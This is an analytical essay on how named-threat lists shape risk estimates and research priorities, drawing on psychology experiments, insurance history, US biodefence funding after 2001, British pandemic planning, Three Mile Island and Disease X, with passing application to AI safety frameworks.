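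These numbers are invented, but Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed the main predictions. For example, people gave a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes". To check whether people were taking the named diseases as a hint from the experimenter, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. A phone number can't be a hint about family size, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

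They also found a stronger effect for probabilities than for frequencies. The students with the car chart were judging frequencies (so many delays out of 100), so they might have made an even larger error if they had been judging probabilities.

Naming more possibilities doesn't always raise the total estimate, however. *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (Carlson and Yates, 1989) found that people very often judged "A or B" to be *less* likely than one of the two alone, which is impossible. They seemed to average the two likelihoods, so a likely event paired with an unlikely one came out somewhere in between. They hadn't misread the phrase as "A or B, but not both". Later tests of support theory found a similar reversal when experimenters named only unlikely parts of an event. Adding a far-fetched scenario to a framework's description of a serious danger could therefore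 make the whole danger look less likely.

### Detail matters less than headings

One result from the 1978 experiments complicates the case against precise threat scenarios. Fischhoff and colleagues varied the amount of detail in the whole tree or in only some branches, and this had small effects. People who saw only a branch's name could estimate quite accurately how troublesome it would look with its details filled in.

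Splitting a branch had a larger effect. When the chart presented the same problems as two branches instead of one, people blamed those problems for about 30% more failures. This seems to be because people give each branch one estimate, however much detail it contains. If people judge lists of AI dangers the same way, adding "a novice with a chatbot" under the heading of biological weapons would change their estimates very little. Giving biological weapons three headings and institutional decline none could change them a lot. Vaguer wording wouldn't fix this, because the problem would be how authors divide up the list.

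Details may make a danger seem more likely when they form a story than when they form a list. Fox, in *The Impact of Extreme Events in Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes a passenger who notices that a neighbour resembles one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001. The passenger pictures him seizing the controls, then a ceramic knife hidden in his bag, and with each detail a hijacking seems more likely. But each added detail can only make the story less probable, because more things have to be true at once. A threat scenario is a sequence of steps, so it may have more in common with Fox's hijacking than with a list of car parts. Fox drew this point from earlier psychology and didn't test it on threat scenarios.

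### What people would pay

Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, asked people what they would pay for flight insurance. People would pay more for a policy covering death from "terrorist acts" than for one covering death from "all possible causes", even though the second policy also covers terrorism. Hogarth (2002), in *Insurance and safety after September 11, 2001*, attributes this to the named scenario being more salient, which made the risk seem greater. Fox reports another comparison, in which people offered more for hospital insurance that covered "any disease or accident" than for insurance that covered a stay "for any reason".

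The purchases were hypothetical, but Johnson and colleagues also pointed to real insurance markets where the same effects seem to occur. Fox and two colleagues found that professional options traders calculated expected values correctly for simple gambles. When the gamble depended on stock prices, however, the traders set higher selling prices for more specific events.

American property insurers made something like the opposite mistake. Until the 1930s they mostly sold "named perils" policies, which paid only for the causes on a list. They then moved to "all perils" policies, which paid for everything except listed exclusions. Kunreuther and Pauly (2012) report in *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance* that because terrorism wasn't a listed exclusion, insurers covered it at almost no extra charge and set aside no reserves for it. They continued to do so after a bombing at the World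 Trade Center in 1993 caused $725 million of insured damage. After the 2001 attacks, which cost about $40 billion in insured losses, many commercial insurers excluded terrorism or charged very high prices for it.

Kunreuther and Pauly suggest that insurers treat any danger below some threshold of probability as if it were zero, until it happens. This fits the history, although we can't tell from the market alone what insurers were thinking. The all-perils policies still paid the victims for a danger that neither they nor their insurers had thought much about, because the contract covered unlisted causes by default. Most AI safety frameworks are closer to named-perils policies, which cover only the causes they list.

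### From estimates to research topics

Participants in these experiments estimated shares, judged probabilities or named a price, but none chose a research topic. A scientist choosing a project also considers what they are good at, who will fund it and whether the problem looks solvable. Some look for dangers that everybody else has missed, so leaving a danger off a prominent list could attract them to it. An inflated estimate of one danger might influence the choice, but we can't learn from these experiments how often or by how much.

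Most participants also worked from a chart or question that somebody else had written. People who write a safety framework can argue with colleagues, consult outside specialists and revise the list the following year. The mechanics' results suggest that individual knowledge isn't enough to correct for a bad list, but they don't measure how well a group of critics would do over several months.

There is a further difference between cars and AI. The causes missing from the short chart were familiar ones, and a reminder would have brought them back. No reminder can bring back an unknown failure route. Kunreuther and Pauly describe a way for insurers to allow for such causes without imagining them. They write the total probability of a claim as

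P = p_K + p_U,

where p_K covers the known causes and p_U covers the rest. An insurer can estimate p_K cause by cause, then use past losses from all unlisted causes to estimate p_U.

Kunreuther and Pauly found no evidence that insurers do this. The method also depends on the past containing enough surprises. If unlisted causes had cost an insurer little or nothing over the previous ten years, it would have had no strong reason to raise its estimate of p_U, even in August 2001.

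## Did naming bioweapon agents draw research away from other microbes?

After the attacks of 2001, the US government committed billions of dollars to research on microbes it had listed by name. Records of American microbiologists' grants and papers may show whether work on other microbes suffered.

### Two lists of dangerous microbes

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on the US government's list of those it regulates as possible weapons. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) traces the list to 1995, when an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. He had faxed a false letterhead that made his home look like a laboratory. No law stopped a private citizen from owning plague bacteria, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

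Congress ordered a list the following year. The committee that wrote it considered how badly an agent affects people, how easily it spreads, and whether vaccines or treatments exist. It also considered whether anyone had already made the agent into a weapon, which favours known threats over new ones. The first version took effect in 1997. It listed 42 agents and applied only to laboratories that shipped or received them.

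In autumn 2001 someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. When the FBI asked which laboratories held anthrax, health officials could name only those that had sent or received it since 1997. Congress passed laws in 2001 and 2002 that extended the rules to anyone who possessed or used a select agent, and added background checks and inspections. By 2014 the select agent list had 65 entries, including some that harm only animals or crops.

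The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, uses a second list to help decide who gets money. Its infectious disease institute, NIAID, began convening experts in February 2002 to rank "priority pathogens". Category A holds the gravest threats, such as smallpox, anthrax, botulism and plague. Categories B and C hold microbes that are harder to use as weapons or less likely to cause widespread harm. Together, the categories cover more than 50 organisms.

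Anthrax and plague are on both NIAID's list and the select agent list. Scientists have a reason to study microbes on NIAID's list because funding is available, but they also have a reason to avoid select agents because the work comes with guards, paperwork and the risk of a fine.

### The letter from 758 microbiologists

NIAID's biodefence budget rose about fortyfold, from $42 million in the 2001 fiscal year to $1.66 billion in 2005. Some microbiologists disliked the change from the start. Stanley Falkow of Stanford University complained in The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research* that there had been "no coordination".

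Miller reported in *Biodefense spending by the numbers* that 758 microbiologists signed an open letter of protest in early 2005. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, circulated the letter, and *Science* published it in March. The signatories described "a massive efflux of funding, institutions, and investigators" from work unrelated to biodefence. They had counted grants on listed bioweapon agents, on model microbes (well-understood ones that biologists use to learn how cells work) and on other disease-causing microbes. The last column below adjusts their counts for the different lengths of the two periods they compared.

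| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | 2001 to January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed bioweapon agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Model microbes | 490 | 289 | down 41% | down 32% |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | down 27% | down 16% |

NIH (2005) argued that the comparison was invalid because the first period lasted five years and the second only four years and four months. The objection is fair, but the yearly rates still fell after the table's correction, which assumes that NIH awards grants evenly through the year. Even if NIH had awarded none in the last four months, the rates would have fallen by 26% for model microbes and 9% for other pathogens.

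The signatories' numbers also suggest that some of the biodefence money was new. If the three groups don't overlap, the total rose from 1,150 grants to 1,243, so grants on listed agents rose by more than grants in the other two groups fell.

NIAID's other main objection was that the signatories had looked at only four study sections, the committees of scientists that rank applications at NIH. The number of study sections that reviewed NIAID's successful applications in bacterial physiology grew from 21 in 2000 to 30 in 2004. If applications had moved to other committees, a count from those four would show a decline that hadn't happened.

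Slides that NIH (2005) prepared that May cover the same four committees and the temporary panels attached to them, so they can be used to check part of this. Between 2000 and 2004, the number of grants that went through the four standing committees fell 46%, from 222 to 119. With the temporary panels included, it fell 12%, from 276 to 242. Most of the apparent collapse was therefore a change in who reviewed the grants. Some of the temporary panels' grants were probably for biodefence, though, and if so, the 12% understates what other research lost.

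The remaining fall was almost entirely in microbial physiology and genetics, the more basic of the two fields, where grants dropped from 119 to 86. Grants in the other field, bacteria and fungi, went from 157 to 156. The drop gives the letter little support, because the largest funder of the physiology and genetics grants was NIH's institute for general medical sciences, not NIAID. That institute cut its awards from 83 to 65, or 22%, while NIAID cut its own from 25 to 20, or 20%.

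If biodefence had been displacing basic microbiology, NIAID should have cut microbiology grants more sharply than an institute that wasn't running the biodefence programme. The numbers are small, and 2004 was a bad year after a good one, but they fit NIH's explanation better than the signatories'. Grants became scarcer across the agency after Congress finished its multi-year doubling of the NIH budget.

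### Following the money at NIAID

The committee counts cover only a small part of NIAID's work. NIAID's reply to the letter also included figures for all its research project grants, the standard grants that fund a particular study.

| Fiscal year | Biodefence grants | Other grants | Biodefence share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 95 | 3,242 | 2.8% |
| 2002 | 190 | 3,398 | 5.3% |
| 2003 | 491 | 3,478 | 12.4% |
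| 2004 | 741 | 3,376 | 18.0% |
| 2005 (estimated) | 887 | 3,280 | 21.3% |

Biodefence grants rose from 95 of 3,337 to an estimated 887 of 4,167. Other research lost almost a fifth of its share of grants, but the number of other grants ended 38 higher than it began, a rise of about 1%. That number had peaked in 2003 and then fallen by 198.

A stricter test is whether other grants would have kept growing without biodefence. Their number rose by 573 in the four years before 2001 but by only 38 in the next four, a marked slowdown. NIAID blamed the rising cost of each grant at a time when its budget was flattening. Its figures are consistent with this. Spending on these other grants rose 23%, from $1,324 million to $1,622 million, but the average cost of one rose from about $408,000 to $495,000, so the extra money funded few additional projects.

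The best comparison is with the rest of NIH, which faced the same Congress and the same end to the budget doubling. From 2001 to 2005, NIAID's budget for everything except biodefence grew by 32%, while the equivalent budget for NIH as a whole grew by 31%. If NIAID had been taking money from its other research to pay for biodefence, the budget for that research should have grown more slowly than NIH's, but it kept pace.

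### What counted as biodefence

All these figures depend on what NIAID called biodefence, and it used the term broadly. Its priority list included influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis, the SARS coronavirus and several common causes of food poisoning, such as *Salmonella* and *Listeria*. The signatories had attached a list of diseases they thought mattered more to public health, and NIH pointed out that three of them (tuberculosis, salmonellosis and shigellosis) were getting biodefence money.

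Being on the list seems to have made a large difference to a microbe's funding. Between 2000 and 2004, NIAID's outside funding rose by 270% for research on *Salmonella*, 560% for *Shigella* and 617% for *Campylobacter*, another cause of food poisoning, all of which were on the list. Funding for two unlisted microbes rose much less, by 40% for malaria and 49% for *Helicobacter pylori*, the stomach ulcer bacterium. NIAID's ordinary budget grew by 46% over the same years, so these two fields would probably have grown about as much without a biodefence programme. NIAID reported only percentages, and a small field can grow sixfold on very little money. Still, this is fairly good evidence that the list steered *new* money towards the microbes on it, and malaria researchers could reasonably feel left behind even though nobody had cut their funding.

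The broad label also makes the grant counts harder to interpret. Before 2003, NIAID paid for work on anthrax and plague out of its general microbiology funds. It then moved this work to the biodefence budget and said the move left room for more grants on other pathogens. Each project that moved would have raised the biodefence count by one and lowered the non-biodefence count by one, even though the research was the same.

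The signatories counted grants by keyword, which has a similar problem. NIAID noted that more grants mentioned "plague" in their abstracts than studied the plague bacterium. Scientists applying for grants have good reason to mention a topic that the funder has named. Some of the 497 grants in the letter may therefore have paid for research that differed from earlier work mainly in how applicants introduced it, though nobody in the dispute said how many.

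A narrower list would probably have diverted more research. If only smallpox, anthrax and a few others had qualified for funding, a *Salmonella* specialist would have had to retrain or go without the money. Because NIAID interpreted "bioterrorism" to include microbes that someone could use to contaminate food, that specialist could apply and keep studying *Salmonella*.

### The cost of changing a scientist's topic

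To estimate how expensive retraining is, the economist Kyle Myers studied NIH competitions that ask for proposals on a set topic (*The Elasticity of Science*, 2020). Each competition sets aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children (Myers, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*).

Myers measured how similar each scientist's earlier work was to the topic of a competition, then looked at who applied. Scientists who already work on brain tumours, for example, give up little by applying to a competition on that topic. Others would have to learn new methods and literature, so they should apply only if the money is good enough. One can infer how much money makes up for a given change of topic from how the decision to apply varies with the funding available and the similarity of the scientist's earlier work.

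The estimated amount needed to get a scientist to change their research by 30%, which Myers found to be a common size of shift, was about $4 million. This is an expected value, the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. A scientist with a one in five chance of winning $2 million can expect $400,000, a tenth of the estimated amount. None of NIH's common types of grant is worth $4 million, even to someone certain to win it.

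Myers also asked whether winning a grant changes what scientists do afterwards. Winners might have been better scientists or keener on the topic to begin with, so Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated constraints on NIH's budget. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the competition. Both effects faded after four to five years.

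These estimates make it seem less likely that microbiologists switched fields en masse after 2001. Scientists would find it easier to connect their existing work to a listed agent than to start again on anthrax. But the estimates come from competitions hundreds of times smaller than NIAID's annual biodefence budget, and a long-running programme may persuade scientists to switch when a single grant can't. A scientist who returns to an old topic after five years may do so because funding for the new one has run out.

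A study of established scientists would also miss effects on students, who have no established topic to abandon. NIAID mentioned that biodefence had created openings for early-career scientists. If a named danger changes who studies what, it may do so mostly by recruiting people who would otherwise have started in another area.

Myers found that more productive scientists tend to pursue targeted grants, and the gain from attracting them may exceed the high cost of getting scientists to switch topics. That would benefit the funder, but it could hurt the topics these scientists would otherwise have worked on, since losing one very productive researcher might hurt a field more than losing two average ones. Myers's estimate doesn't include this possible loss.

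NIAID's figures hint that applicants did shift toward biodefence funding. In 2004 it funded 25.9% of biodefence applications (316 grants) and 23.5% of the others (845 grants). These rates imply about 1,220 biodefence applications and 3,600 others, so roughly a quarter of all applications were for biodefence, a field that had 95 active grants three years earlier. The figures can't show how many applicants had changed their research and how many had changed only how they described it.

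### The price of studying a select agent

Many scientists had a different worry about the new security laws, which they expected to drive people away from the microbes the government most wanted them to study. When officials published the tightened rules, Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that more than 1,500 institutions would each have to spend between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year.

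Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2010) looked for such effects in the published literature on anthrax and Ebola. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes hospital infections and isn't a select agent. After 2002, the number of papers on both listed agents rose, more institutions took part, and new authors came in, so the feared exodus didn't happen. Many of the newcomers soon left, which didn't happen with *Klebsiella*. Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

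Funding had grown much faster than the number of papers, however. Morse gives these averages from the study:

| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Accounts of the *Klebsiella* control differ. Graber, in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, a short podcast for *Scientific American*, said that its figures "stayed the same". Morse's numbers show a fall of about a third, and they are more reliable because Morse was reviewing the study in detail, while Graber gave no figures for the control. Graber may have been thinking of the change in author turnover, which *Klebsiella* research did not share.

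The discrepancy matters because the control shows how much costs would have risen without the security laws. If a *Klebsiella* paper cost about 1.5 times as much after 2002 for unrelated reasons, those reasons could also account for part of the rise for anthrax and Ebola. Dividing by that increase leaves a 3.7-fold rise for anthrax and a 1.5-fold rise for Ebola. Elizabeth Casman, who led the team, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that the price had gone up by "maybe a factor of 5" for anthrax and 2 for Ebola, figures that don't adjust for the control.

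Even the lower figures don't reflect the effect of the security rules alone. Morse points out that the study didn't consider what kind of research people were doing, and that animal experiments in high-security laboratories had become more expensive. NIAID was also pushing scientists to develop drugs and vaccines, which can take a lot of money and produce few papers. And because grants take years to produce publications, a sudden increase in funding would have lowered the ratio for a while under any rules.

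Scientists' accounts suggest that the rules were part of the cause. Some told Casman that their work took twice as long because of the paperwork, and that research money was being spent on guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, waited about a month for access to a top-security laboratory in 1998, but by 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months just to start training in a less secure one. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had used research funds for compulsory security upgrades.

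Later additions to the list had a more direct effect. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues interviewed people at universities, companies and public laboratories about the rules. When regulators added the SARS coronavirus to the list in 2012, many of the scientists who studied it shut down their programmes and moved to microbes that weren't select agents. One of them already knew the paperwork from earlier work on a select agent. Several universities said they had hired few or no select agent researchers in recent years, but had kept hiring people to study tuberculosis and other unlisted microbes that need similar containment.

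Some veterinary laboratories also stopped testing for select agents because they feared penalties for documentation mistakes. That could delay the discovery of a natural outbreak. Berger and colleagues spoke to a limited number of people and did not estimate how common any of this was. But their examples run counter to the usual worry that naming a danger draws research away from other subjects, since research on SARS itself suffered because officials had singled it out as a special threat.

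Scientists have proposed ways to remove agents from the list. *Trimming tiers* sets out "priority" experiments that could show an agent to be less dangerous than regulators had assumed, which would let them relax the rules or drop the agent. If agents were easier to remove, listing them would do less lasting damage to research on them.

### What biodefence displaced

NIAID's main defence of the new money was that the administration had decided after the attacks to spend it on biodefence, and that if NIH didn't get it, the defence or homeland security department would. On this account, if NIAID had turned the money down, malaria researchers would have got none of it, and academic microbiologists might have got less. That is plausible for 2002, although NIAID had an obvious interest in believing it.

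A critic quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wanted to define the cost more broadly, to include any new funding diverted from public health. Whether there was such a cost depends on what Congress would have done with $1.5 billion a year if nobody had mailed the anthrax. It might have spent some of the money on clinics and vaccines or might equally have cut taxes, and grant records can't show which.

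The records contain little evidence that biodefence took existing funding from other microbes, but fairly good evidence that listed microbes got most of the growth in funding. There is less evidence about whether researchers moved. Applicants and new authors did enter biodefence, but nobody traced where they had come from, and Myers's estimates suggest that few established scientists would have moved far. The best-documented displacement happened within research on the named agents, where security and paperwork used up money and time meant for experiments.

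It is harder to say how much of this was due to the lists and how much to the anthrax letters, which prompted much of the spending. Other countries worded the threat differently. Morse describes how Germany treated bioterrorism as one part of the broader problem of infectious disease, kept its existing biosafety laws and passed no new ones in response to the attacks of 2001. But Germany's anthrax letters were all hoaxes, so it also had much less to be alarmed about. Even if German microbiologists changed their choice of topics less than their American colleagues did, the wording may not explain the difference.

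## What happens when the disaster planned for is not the one that comes?

For 15 years the British government ranked an influenza pandemic as the gravest civil emergency it faced, but the pandemic that came was a coronavirus. American nuclear regulators worried most about the sudden break of a huge pipe, but in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the reactor lost coolant through a valve that stuck open. Official inquiries later examined both sets of plans, using memos and minutes that outsiders rarely see. But governments order such inquiries after failures, so the two cases can show how a planning scenario misleads people but not how often.

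### Britain's two diseases

For each danger on its national list, the British government wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a challenging but plausible version of the event with numbers for planners to use. Like AI safety frameworks, the list had an entry test. In 2014 and 2016, officials left out anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. Each scenario also had to be representative of the consequences planners might face.

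In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024) found that officials had written only two scenarios for human infectious disease, one for pandemic influenza and one for a new disease modelled on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03.

| Year of assessment | Deaths, pandemic influenza | Deaths, new infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
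| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The influenza figures came from a short multiplication. Planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die. For the 67 million people in the UK in 2020, that gives

67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths.

This calculation leaves out anything the government might do to slow the virus, because officials thought the effect of countermeasures was too hard to predict. In the SARS-like scenario, they assumed that contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Covid-19, which killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, fell between the large outbreak that nobody could stop and the small one that was always contained.

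The preparations matched the scenarios. The government's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, assumed that a new virus almost certainly could not be contained. It aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, and it encouraged healthy people to carry on as normal. For dangerous new diseases, the health service had four specialist centres for airborne infections, with two beds each, and Public Health England planned for a few hundred cases at most. No exercise in any of the four nations practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

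Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that planning for the wrong virus was a much smaller error than planning to live with the consequences of a pandemic instead of preventing them. Hancock had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited and then kept for 18 months, but his argument is persuasive. If officials had replaced "influenza" with "a respiratory virus" and kept the assumption that nobody could stop it, they would have had little more reason to build a testing system. That unstated assumption probably did more harm than the name of the disease, which was the most visible part of the scenario.

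### The warnings

Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at Britain's public health laboratories, wrote in 2003 that SARS might return and that the country needed more laboratory capacity, contact tracers and isolation beds. In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to swine flu, worried that people would read a reasonable worst case as a prediction. Mark Walport told the inquiry he had begun to sound "like a broken record" about using the risk assessment to drive prevention too. As the government's chief scientific adviser, he had urged the prime minister to do this in 2013 and repeated the point to officials twice in 2014.

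Officials came closest to rehearsing Covid-19 in February 2016, in an exercise called Alice. They imagined an outbreak of MERS, a deadlier relative of SARS, with 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its own outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced a list of 12 actions, including a briefing on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. Nobody was given responsibility for any of them, and the health department did not finish the briefing or the comparison. That September it paused its work on East Asian quarantine in a "workload prioritisation exercise".

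Secrecy made things worse. The association representing English councils first heard of Exercise Alice in autumn 2022, and its chief executive said that knowing about quarantine would have changed local planning.

Influenza planning was also in poor shape, which suggests that influenza had not used up all the effort. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a simulated influenza pandemic, which showed that Britain's plans and capacity couldn't cope with a severe one. The following February a committee chaired by the prime minister asked for scenarios with different kinds of pandemic and for more radical ways to control transmission. Neither request made it into the work plan of the board set up to follow up on Cygnus. The board didn't meet for a year from November 2018, and nobody updated the 2011 strategy. Hallett also describes what was a direct case of crowding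 out, in which the government moved resources to Operation Yellowhammer, its planning for leaving the European Union without a deal, and paused work on pandemic preparedness as a result. Influenza had been at the top of the national list for over a decade, and it evidently still got too little money and attention.

### What the influenza plans were good for

Officials had a reasonable defence. Experts across the Western world considered influenza the greatest pandemic threat, and Hallett agrees that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, said her staff lacked the capacity to write many pandemic scenarios. Officials planned instead to build capabilities around a good scenario and adapt them to whatever came, an approach the health department called "ready for flu, ready for anything".

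Some of this worked. Britain entered 2020 with a stockpile of protective equipment for influenza, though it had trouble getting the equipment to hospitals quickly. Ministers started from a draft influenza bill when they wrote the emergency Coronavirus Act. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, called influenza "an imperfect model for Covid-19", which seems fair. The equipment and legal powers carried over to the new virus, but the strategy for using them didn't, and the government almost entirely abandoned it.

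Planning around a named disease has also gone well. After Ebola broke out in West Africa, Britain screened travellers from affected countries and traced contacts, and none of its three patients infected anyone else. South Korea and Taiwan prepared for Covid-19 largely by learning from MERS and SARS. Their planners also had precise threats in mind, but these happened to be coronaviruses, and the planners had concluded from experience that a government could stop one.

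Having a scenario didn't make British leaders act on it, either. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* called February 2020 "a lost month". All four governments knew that in the reasonable worst case up to 80% of people would catch the virus, yet they failed to speed up their response. Mark Sedwill, the country's top civil servant at the time, thought ministers had spent too much time on how likely the worst case was and too little on what would probably happen, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*.

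### Five routes instead of one virus

Hallett recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range, including long-term risks and how emergencies combine. Officials had already put more generic pandemic scenarios into the 2022 risk assessment. The UK Government (2025) broadly accepted the recommendations and agreed that it should not plan around a single scenario in isolation.

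The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* replaced the 2011 strategy in March 2026. The government now treats the cause of the next pandemic as unknown and organises its planning by how a disease spreads: through the air, by mouth, through blood or sex, by touch, or through carriers such as mosquitoes. A plan for airborne disease can cover influenza, a coronavirus or a previously unknown virus. The Institute of Biomedical Science, which represents laboratory staff, praised the change as more realistic (IBMS, 2026).

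This system still uses reasonable worst cases. The public health agency UKHSA (2026) committed to start developing variations of them for every route of transmission. The government has therefore kept its numbers and stories and added more, and its officials now talk more about capabilities, such as testing, that would help against many diseases.

The UK Government has funded the new approach. Its *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* promised services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, which nobody had a reason to build under the old scenarios. But the £1 billion is for health protection in general, and after Covid-19 any government would probably have spent more on testing, whatever scenarios it had used.

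### The largest pipe in the plant

A nuclear reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it can melt if it loses its cooling water. American regulators required companies to show that their plants' safety systems could handle a set of specified failures, called "design-basis accidents", without releasing dangerous amounts of radiation. The most important was the loss-of-coolant accident, which federal rules defined as a pipe break of any size, up to a complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling system with water pouring out of both ends.

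This wording covered small breaks, but engineers concentrated on the largest one because they expected a plant that could handle it to handle anything less. For the people in the control room, though, a small leak differs from a large one in more than the amount of water lost. A huge break empties the system in under a minute, so machines have to respond automatically, while a small leak can go on for hours, which gives operators time to step in and make it worse.

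At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened to let off pressure and failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators believed it had closed. Emergency pumps began replacing the lost water. But another instrument made the system look too full, and the operators had been trained never to let it fill completely, so they cut the flow. Water escaped for more than two hours, and about half the reactor's core melted.

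Four years earlier, a team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had ranked the dangers differently. In the Reactor Safety Study (1975), it tried to estimate the probability of many accidents instead of choosing the worst one to design against. For each type it multiplied two quantities:

frequency of core damage = frequency of the break × chance that cooling then fails.

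The team estimated the chance of a large pipe break at about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of the smallest category of break at about 1 in 1,000. If cooling failed equally often after both, small breaks would damage ten times as many cores. The team also attributed a large share of the risk to human error and to disturbances that involved no broken pipe.

Those results had little effect on the research programme. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis criticised the study for understating its uncertainties, but accepted that small leaks, disturbances and human errors were important. It told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that neither its researchers nor its regulators had adequately reflected this in their priorities. The group wrote this before the accident, so its criticism did not come from hindsight. It is strong evidence that a research programme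 can stay focused on a favoured scenario after better analysis has shown that others deserve attention.

The same kind of valve had already stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there cut the emergency cooling too. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the fault in time. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that designed both reactors, warned colleagues that the fuel might have been damaged at higher power, and wanted operators told to leave the pumps on. The company had not passed his advice to its customers when the accident happened 13 months after his warning.

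### What the investigators concluded

President Carter appointed a commission, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1979 it described a "preoccupation" with large-break accidents and an attitude that smaller ones needed no analysis if plants could control the large ones. It judged that combinations of minor failures deserved thorough study because they happen much more often. It added that, based on the Reactor Safety Study's own figures, the industry should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within the roughly 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run.

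One commissioner, the nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford, disagreed with part of this. In *Supplemental View*, he wrote that engineers had already analysed and predicted small-break accidents, so the accident gave no grounds for new fears about reactors, though he agreed that small breaks needed more emphasis. Congress's auditors came to a similar view of the facts after comparing eight investigations. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980) reported that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had thought most of them unimportant given its strategy for licensing reactors.

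On this evidence, specialists had warned in writing of the dangers behind both Three Mile Island and Covid-19, but the chosen scenario affected how much their warnings seemed to matter. That problem may be easier to fix than a failure of imagination.

The work on large breaks also helped in an unplanned way. About ten hours into the accident, hydrogen from the damaged core ignited inside the concrete building around the reactor. The building held because engineers had designed it to withstand the steam pressure from a broken main pipe, and the burn reached only about half that pressure. As with Britain's stockpiles, preparing for the wrong disaster provided useful equipment but did much less to help people work out what was happening.

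Research changed quickly. The government's test reactor in Idaho was built to study large breaks, and engineers ran their first large-break test with nuclear fuel there in December 1978. They ran a small-break test in November 1979. The NRC later put much more work into operator behaviour, severe accidents and probability estimates like Rasmussen's.

Nuclear plants also rewrote their emergency instructions. The old ones were organised by type of accident, so operators had to identify the accident before they could look up what to do. The new ones start from symptoms. If the core is short of cooling, operators restore cooling, whatever the cause. This works even if nobody imagined the particular accident beforehand. It is somewhat like testing an AI model for unexpected behaviour in general.

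### Disease X

Symptom-based instructions work for a reactor because every serious accident threatens the same core. Vaccine developers have a harder problem, since a vaccine has to match a particular germ. The World Health Organization (WHO) keeps a list of diseases that urgently need research. The 2017 list included SARS and MERS, and in 2018 the WHO added "Disease X", which stood for an unknown germ that might cause the next pandemic.

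Disease X is an unusual entry because nothing about the threat is specified except its name. Its main use is to reserve part of the budget for surprises. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international vaccine fund, acted on this idea between December 2018 and February 2019. It promised up to $53 million to three groups for technologies that could quickly produce a vaccine against a new germ: $34 million to the German company CureVac, $10.6 million to the University of Queensland and $8.4 million to Imperial College London. This is clear evidence that the Disease X entry affected funding. All three groups then tried to make Covid-19 vaccines, but none of those vaccines was approved.

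The successes owed more to work on a named disease, MERS. Scientists at the US infectious disease institute NIAID and their collaborators had worked out how to hold the MERS virus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. They made the same change to the new coronavirus's spike, and the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Oxford team had already tested a MERS vaccine built the same way as its later one for Covid-19. This suggests that lists of specific threats don't only narrow research, since work on one threat can help with another.

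In 2018, NIAID's Barney Graham and Nancy Sullivan had proposed a way to get this benefit more widely. Roughly 25 families of viruses are known to infect people, and the members of a family resemble one another. Researchers would choose one or two "prototype pathogens" from each family, learn which protein a vaccine should target and how to stabilise it, and take a trial vaccine through early human tests. If an unfamiliar relative appeared, they could adapt the design instead of starting from nothing. The approach still needs specific viruses to work on, but researchers choose them for what they can learn about related viruses as well as for the danger each one poses. It helps less if the new virus differs from its prototype in a feature the vaccine design depends on, and not at all if the virus comes from an unknown family.

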